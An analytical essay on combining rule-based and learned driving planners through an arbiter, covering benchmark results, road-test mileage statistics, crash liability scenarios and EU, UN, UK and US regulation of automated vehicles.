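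GIGAFLOW's result is also hard to reproduce. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, it trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes planners built on similar ideas that performed worse than GIGAFLOW on other benchmarks. These planners exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. nuPlan might not expose that last fault, since its reactive vehicles brake for anything in front of them. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play planners can also diverge from human behaviour, so a score of 93.8 does not show that GIGAFLOW would meet the policy's human-likeness condition.

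*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) poses a stronger challenge to the rule-based default. It reports that one learned planner, trained without human driving data and run without a fallback planner, scores highest on both Val14 and interPlan. If independent tests confirm this, the case for a rule-based default will depend much more on readability than on driving performance. But the training scenes included construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians, which also appear in interPlan, so interPlan is a weaker test of how this planner handles unfamiliar situations.

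Better rules could also remove the need for some overrides. Distelzweig and colleagues' 2025 planner, which adds lane-change proposals to PDM-Closed's own, draws each new speed profile as a cubic curve from the car's present speed to a target speed. Its scores depend on the number of proposals:

| Planner | Proposals | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 15 | 92.28 | 41.88 |
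| PDM-Closed | 60 | 91.26 | 42.96 |
| With proposals for other lanes | 30 | 91.91 | 59.07 |
| With proposals for other lanes | 60 | 91.60 | 63.66 |

With 60 proposals, this rule-based planner scores almost ten points higher than Mosaic on interPlan and about the same as SAH-Drive. It loses less than a point on Val14. Giving PDM-Closed more proposals in its own lane barely helped. A designer could therefore get much of the benefit of overrides from lane-change rules that an engineer can read.

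The improved planner still uses a scorer close to nuPlan's, and it changed lanes among IDM vehicles that brake for merging cars. But it would still be a better baseline than PDM-Closed for testing the policy. If few overrides improve on this baseline's plans, the learned planner may not be worth the extra complexity.

### How many miles a road test needs

Road tests avoid the problems of simulated traffic, but serious failures are so rare that proving a low rate takes an enormous distance. If failures occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of having none in *n* miles is

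$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-rn}$$

If a car fails at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability that it drives *n* miles without a failure is e^(−*rn*). The 95 per cent upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. That happens when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After a million miles without a failure, the true rate could still be about three per million miles.

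If the target is fewer than one serious failure per 100 million miles, showing that the system meets it takes about 300 million miles without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474 million. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026, but even 200 million miles without a failure would only show that the rate is below about 1.5 per 100 million.

A combined system needs this evidence for the miles in which the learned planner overrides the rule-based one. If overrides cover 18.6 per cent of driving, collecting 300 million override miles takes about 1.6 billion miles of driving (300 million divided by 0.186). A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take about 32 years to cover that distance.

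The 18.6 per cent comes from Mosaic's simulations and is a share of time steps in which the learned plan scored higher. The share of miles would be smaller if overrides happened mostly at low speed, and the policy's margins would reduce it further:

| Share of miles driven under overrides | Total miles needed for 300 million override miles |
|---|---|
| 18.6% | 1.6 billion |
| 5% | 6 billion |
| 1% | 30 billion |

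A stricter arbiter thus makes its own overrides harder to test. It also exposes people to fewer of them, so the designer may accept a higher failure rate per override mile. If overrides cover 1 per cent of driving, a failure rate of one in a million override miles adds one failure per 100 million miles overall. Demonstrating that failure rate takes 3 million override miles, or 300 million miles of driving in total.

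The calculation also assumes that the software and the kinds of road stay the same. If engineers retrain the learned planner during the test, the earlier miles no longer provide direct evidence about the new version. A low failure rate also would not show that the overrides were better than the rule-based plans they replaced, because the rule-based planner might have driven the same miles more safely.

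Engineers can learn faster from milder events, such as an override that forces another driver to brake hard. The car must drive 30,000 override miles without such an event to show that it happens less than once in 10,000 override miles. Since overrides make up 18.6 per cent of miles, that requires about 160,000 miles in total. But fewer hard-braking events mean fewer crashes only if the two have similar causes.

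### What silent running can and cannot add

In silent running, both planners and the arbiter operate in a car while a human driver or the rule-based planner controls it. The car records the arbiter's choices but does not act on them. This shows how often the arbiter would override the rule-based plan on real roads, with real perception errors, and whether the software makes each decision in time.

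Silent running also tests the forecasts. Three seconds after predicting where a cyclist will be, the car can compare the prediction with where the cyclist went. Engineers can then find the situations in which the constant-velocity assumption fails, without relying on a traffic simulator. If a human is driving, the recordings can also show possible missed overrides, such as when the human drives around a van that the arbiter would have waited behind.

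The consequences of an override remain unknown because the car never carries it out. If the arbiter chooses to overtake a cyclist but the car stays behind for 30 seconds, the log will contain up to 300 decisions to begin overtaking and none from the middle of the manoeuvre, when returning control to the rule-based planner is most dangerous. The log also cannot show whether the cyclist would have wobbled or an oncoming driver would have braked.

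Engineers can check whether the first second or so of the learned plan would have crossed anyone's actual path. After that, other people's recorded movements become less reliable evidence, because those people were reacting to what the car actually did. The recorded scenes are still good starting points for paired simulations, which can run through the whole override, but silent miles cannot count towards the 300 million override miles.

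## Assigning responsibility for an override

If a car with one planner crashes, investigators can ask whether the plan it followed was reasonable. If the car had two planners, the plan it didn't follow might have prevented the crash, so investigators and courts also have to decide who was responsible for the choice between the two plans.

### One crash in two versions

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is crossing 30 metres ahead, in the middle of the car's lane. One planner proposes to hold the car's speed and pass behind the pedestrian with about 2 metres to spare. The other proposes to brake at once at 4 metres per second squared, which would stop the car about 6 metres short of the pedestrian. The arbiter chooses to pass. When the car is 10 metres away, the pedestrian turns back. Even emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop the car,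 so it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h.

The two versions differ in which planner proposed which plan:

- **Override crash.** The rule-based plan is to stop and the learned plan is to pass. A van is following 10 metres behind. The arbiter's forecast assumes that the van will not brake, so it predicts that the van would hit a braking car after 2.2 seconds. The arbiter counts this against stopping, finds the learned plan clearly safer and more human-like, and overrides.
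- **Refusal crash.** The rule-based plan is to pass and the learned plan is to stop. There is no van. The arbiter scores both plans under several forecasts, and in a few of them the pedestrian slows or turns back. The learned plan leads by 0.06 on safety, but the margin is 0.10, so the car keeps the rule-based plan.

In both versions, the arbiter could have chosen to stop the car at any of five decisions in the first 0.4 seconds. After that, braking at 4 metres per second squared would no longer have stopped it in time.

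| | Override crash | Refusal crash |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, if there is one | Could see the pedestrian, but not which planner was in control | Could see the pedestrian, but not that a safer plan had lost |
| Manufacturer | Could have tested whether drivers behind brake when the car does | Could have rerun refusals near pedestrians with the override forced |
| Supplier of the learned planner | Could know how its planner treats people who are crossing, but did not control the arbiter | Supplied the better plan, but did not control the margin |
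| People who set the margin | Could know that a margin does not correct a wrong forecast | Could know how many good overrides a margin of 0.10 blocks |

A higher margin might not have prevented the override crash, because the forecast greatly overstated the danger of stopping. A van driver who took a second to react and then braked at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped about 4 metres behind the car. The manufacturer controlled the forecast and could have found this error before selling the car. The supplier of the learned planner may be partly to blame if it knew, but did not tell the manufacturer, that its training data contained few pedestrians who turn back.

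The margin of 0.10 caused the refusal crash, since a margin of 0.05 would have let the learned plan override. The people who set the margin could still defend it, despite the pedestrian's injury, if tests had shown, for example, that lowering it to 0.05 would prevent four crashes but cause six others over the same distance. If nobody ran such a test, they have no evidence that 0.10 was reasonable.

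### Supervised and driverless cars

A Level 2 driver must supervise the car, while the people in a Level 4 car are only passengers, according to the definitions in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the US road safety regulator. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets separate UN rules for supervised cars.

An attentive Level 2 driver could only just have prevented either crash. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 26 metres to stop. With the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, that leaves about 0.3 seconds to decide that the car is not going to brake. Waiting until the pedestrian turns back would be too late, because the car covers the last 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, before the driver can react. No driver can supervise the choice between two planners, though the law may still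 hold the driver responsible for not braking.

A jury may blame a manufacturer for the design of a system that a human was supposed to supervise, even if the driver was also at fault. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that Tesla was one third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The case concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so it gives little guidance on an arbiter's choice.

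Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, too, a car is not driving itself if someone is monitoring it in order to step in immediately. When an authorised car does drive itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, and a company known as the authorised self-driving entity takes responsibility for its behaviour. The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

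That standard applies to what the car does, whichever planner proposed it. A careful and competent driver would probably have slowed down for someone standing in the lane, so the car's driving looks equally poor in both crashes. In June 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) comes closer to addressing the choice between planners, because it treats software as a product and helps injured people obtain evidence. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers cars placed on the market by that date.

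A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. For the pedestrian, a claim would go through these steps:

1. The pedestrian presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At the pedestrian's request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court limits this to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
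3. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the car was defective.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the court presumes a defect or a causal link, provided that the pedestrian shows it is likely.
5. The manufacturer may try to rebut either presumption.

In the override crash, the pedestrian would want the forecast for the van. In the refusal crash, useful evidence would be the learned plan, its lead of 0.06 and the test results behind the margin. A court can also require the manufacturer to present its evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. A raw log of 600 decisions a minute would not meet that requirement, but an override record with a reason code might.

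The manufacturer of the car is liable even if the defect came from a planner it bought. The planner's supplier is also liable if the planner was defective and made the car defective. But the supplier can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the car's design or the manufacturer's instructions. The supplier of the learned planner would have a good defence in the override crash if the manufacturer wrote the faulty forecast, and a better one in the refusal crash, where its planner proposed to stop. Engineers who set the margin as employees are not liable as manufacturers, but their company is.

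If several companies are liable, the pedestrian can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek a share from the others. The directive lets a manufacturer waive this right by contract when the other company is a small software supplier, so a carmaker that buys a planner from a start-up could end up paying for the planner's errors.

Under the European Union's rules, a supervising driver's failure to brake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the pedestrian. The pedestrian's own fault can reduce it, and turning back in front of a car might count as fault. In the Miami case, Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages because the jury assigned the rest of the fault to the driver.

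The manufacturer also remains responsible for software under its control after the sale. It cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose later if the cause was an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. For example, if a year of driving data shows that a margin of 0.10 blocks many overrides that would have prevented crashes, leaving the margin unchanged could make the manufacturer liable for later refusal crashes.

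### The rejected plan as evidence

In many US states, a person who sues over a defective design has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Plaintiffs usually have to pay experts to develop one. If a car that hits a pedestrian has stored its rejected plans, the pedestrian's lawyers can make part of this argument by pointing to a rejected plan that would have stopped the car.

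But a rejected plan is only an alternative decision, not an alternative design. To follow it, the car would have needed a different forecast or margin, which would also have changed thousands of other decisions. The lawyers would still have to show that the changed arbiter was a better design overall. They would also have to show that the rejected plan would have worked, because the car never carried it out. In the override crash, that would mean simulating what the van would have done.

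The EU directive could matter here, since under it a product is not defective merely because a better product or update exists or appears later. That protects a manufacturer whose rule-based planner drives worse than a competitor's learned one, but the protection is less obvious when the better plan came from the same car.

Rejected plans also give a biased picture if people examine them only after crashes. Suppose the arbiter's choices prevent 50 crashes in a year, but in 20 other crashes the rejected plan would have been better. Lawyers will see only the 20, because prevented crashes don't lead to lawsuits. To show that the arbiter prevented the other 50, the manufacturer also needs stored plans from uneventful drives and paired simulations of what the rejected plans would have done.

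A manufacturer may therefore be tempted to delete each rejected plan as soon as the arbiter has chosen. The directive's disclosure rule discourages a company from hiding a plan, but it covers only evidence the company has and does not require the car to store the plan. The manufacturer could also avoid having such evidence by removing the second planner, even if that made the car less safe.

Deleting plans is also risky for the manufacturer. If the records are too thin to explain the crash, a court may be more willing to find that the pedestrian faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect, and the manufacturer would have less evidence to rebut the presumption. Missing data can also make a company look worse than the data would have. In the Miami case, Tesla said it could not find the crash data, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car, and the plaintiffs used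 it at trial.

Regulators could require every car with an arbiter to store both the learned plan and the rule-based one, so that no company gains a legal advantage over its competitors by keeping fewer records. The requirement should cover the whole drive, so that manufacturers can also show when their arbiters prevented crashes.

### What the UN rules require

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts is a global technical regulation, which each country has to bring into its own law, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

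Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News (2026) reported that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated cars, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

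The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. An approval authority can therefore examine the arbiter before anyone is hurt. How closely authorities will look is uncertain, because the official guidance is still a draft. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

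The UN standard requires a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of the draft guidance, this comparison is general and technology-neutral, and it is up to manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may compare the car with data on real drivers or with a model of good driving behaviour, and the guidance favours neither. The standard differs from the policy's human-likeness condition because a car that drives in an unusual way could still meet it if it was safe enough.

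Cars also need a recorder similar to an aircraft's black box. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes time-stamped entries that show, for example, when the automated system braked, signalled or turned on lights, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened before, during and after an event. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a working group agreed in April 2026 to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

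In the example, the car hits the pedestrian about 2.5 seconds after the arbiter's first chance to stop, so those images would cover the whole decision. Investigators could see the pedestrian and find out when the car braked. But neither TRL's description nor the agreed change to the images mentions rejected plans, so investigators could not tell an override crash from a refusal crash using a recorder that stores only these items.

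### US crash reports and state rules

Under NHTSA's order, which took effect in June 2025, manufacturers and operators must report a crash within five days if it involved a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The requirement applies to Level 2 and driverless cars if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Both versions of the pedestrian crash therefore need a report.

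Reporting duties differ for less serious crashes. If a driverless car swerved around the pedestrian, hit a wall and needed towing, its manufacturer would have to report the crash within five days. The manufacturer of a Level 2 car would not have to report the same crash if no airbag opened and nobody went to hospital. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises this gap. The gap could hide bad overrides in Level 2 cars, where a human is supposed to catch them.

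The order's fields include the version of the automation software, whether the car was within its operating area, how the car was moving before the crash, and a written narrative. A company could explain the arbiter's choice in the narrative but ask the regulator to keep that part confidential. If regulators want to compare overrides across manufacturers, they need a separate field for which planner was in control and why the arbiter chose it.

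The order also covers companies that make automated driving equipment, and its mailing list includes Nvidia and Mobileye. Only one company has to report each crash unless another has materially different information. In the refusal crash, a supplier might have such information if its own logs show that its planner proposed to stop, and it would then have to file its own report.

The administration is still developing federal rules on how automated cars must drive, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (July 2026). The transport department's September 2026 strategy creates no new binding duties, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*, though investigations of defects and recalls continue. Such an investigation can cover the arbiter, since Cruise's recall changed how the software responded to a collision.

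Starting in July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice is for the violation, regardless of whether the learned or the rule-based planner caused it.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Do they reach the choice between planners? |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Applies to products placed on the market after 8 December | Yes, after someone is harmed, through disclosed evidence |
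| UN Regulation 185 | Countries can object until the end of January 2027 | Yes, if the safety case covers the arbiter |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Full operation planned for the second half of 2027 | Its driving standard covers only behaviour |
| US crash-reporting order | In force | Only if the company describes the choice |
| California's notices to manufacturers | In force since July 2026 | No, only traffic violations |

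### What the safety case should argue about the arbiter

Two standards can help a manufacturer write the safety case. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, organises a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and sets no pass mark for driving performance. ISO/TS 5083, an international specification from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems.

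The main claim about the arbiter should be that choosing between the two planners makes the car at least as safe as using the rule-based planner alone with the same verifier. Evidence that each planner is good on its own cannot establish this, since SAH-Drive scored worse with some learned planners than PDM-Closed did alone. The manufacturer needs to support several narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would count against it |
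|---|---|---|
| Overrides rarely make the outcome worse | Paired simulations of each override with the rule-based plan | Overrides followed by hard braking or near misses |
| Refusals rarely leave the car in avoidable danger | Random and high-risk refusals rerun with the override forced | Crashes that the rejected plan would have avoided |
| The margin allows for errors in the scores | Forecasts compared with what people actually did | Errors larger than the margin assumes |
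| The planners, verifier and scorer do not share a serious blind spot | Tests with a different forecast or a reachable set | Dangerous plans that only the second check rejects |
| The car can return control safely | Simulated handovers at every stage of a manoeuvre | Returns of control followed by emergency stops |
| These results apply to the software now in use | New tests after any change to a planner, the forecast or the margin | A version in customers' cars that nobody tested |

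A test with a realistic van driver would have exposed the fault behind the override crash. The refusal crash might have happened even with a good safety case, because every margin blocks some useful overrides. The safety case should include the wrong and missed overrides expected at several margins, the reason for choosing one margin, and the name of the person who approved that choice. After a refusal crash, investigators could then check whether the company had considered this kind of mistake.

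UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are on the road. Suppose the safety case claims that at most one override in 1,000 leads to hard braking, but the fleet records 18 such events in 10,000 overrides. The claim predicts at most ten on average, and if it were true, a count of 18 or more would occur by chance only about once in 70 times. The company should then investigate, and perhaps raise the margin or suspend overrides in the situations where the events occurred, without waiting for a crash.

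The company has to decide in advance who can change the margin required for an override. If the carmaker sets that margin but only the supplier sees the learned planner's errors, neither can keep the safety case accurate alone. Their contract should require the supplier to report those errors and the carmaker to test each new learned planner before it may override the rule-based one.

### Whether an interpretable default deserves legal credit

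A manufacturer might argue that courts and regulators should treat a rule-based default more leniently because people can read the reasons behind it. This argument matters most if the default is somewhat less safe than a learned planner, since a default that is equally safe or safer does not need leniency.

The best argument for giving readable software credit is that engineers can repair it faster. Suppose a rule-based car has 2.4 crashes per 100 million miles when it has no new faults, and a learned one has 2.0. Once a year, each develops a fault that adds 2 crashes per 100 million miles until engineers fix it. If the rule-based fault takes five weeks to repair and the learned one takes six months, the averages over the year are about 2.6 and 3.0, so the rule-based car is safer. If engineers can repair the learned planner in two months, its average falls to about 2.3, and the learned car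 is safer.

The example also weakens the case for special credit. If faster repairs prevent crashes, they lower the crash rate, and a regulator that measures safety over a long enough period will already reward that. Special credit would count the same benefit twice. It would also rest on an assumption about repair times that the Cruise recall only weakly supports.

Readable reasons also let an injured person find out what went wrong and prove it in court, and they let the public see whether a company made an acceptable trade-off. A crash rate does not measure these benefits, but they help the injured person more than the manufacturer. In the refusal crash, a readable plan makes it easier to show that the rules assumed the pedestrian would keep walking. A manufacturer can hardly ask for a lower safety standard on the ground that its product makes claims against the company easier to prove.

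A passenger may choose a car whose decisions are easier to explain, even if it is more likely to injure someone. People outside the car, such as pedestrians, have the strongest reason to object, because they did not choose to accept that risk.

Existing law gives interpretability little direct credit. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes the UN rules as technology-neutral and performance-based, so a readable planner has to meet the same standard as a learned one. The test under the EU directive is also how safe the product is. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and technical features, which gives them a reason to examine how readability affects safety, but not to accept a less safe product because it is readable.

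The directive indirectly favors readable software. A court is more likely to presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove one, and a manufacturer that can trace its software's decisions can more easily rebut that presumption. The size of this advantage seems about right. Regulators could add to it by approving changes more quickly when engineers can show exactly what a change affects, while holding learned and rule-based planners to the same limit on harm.
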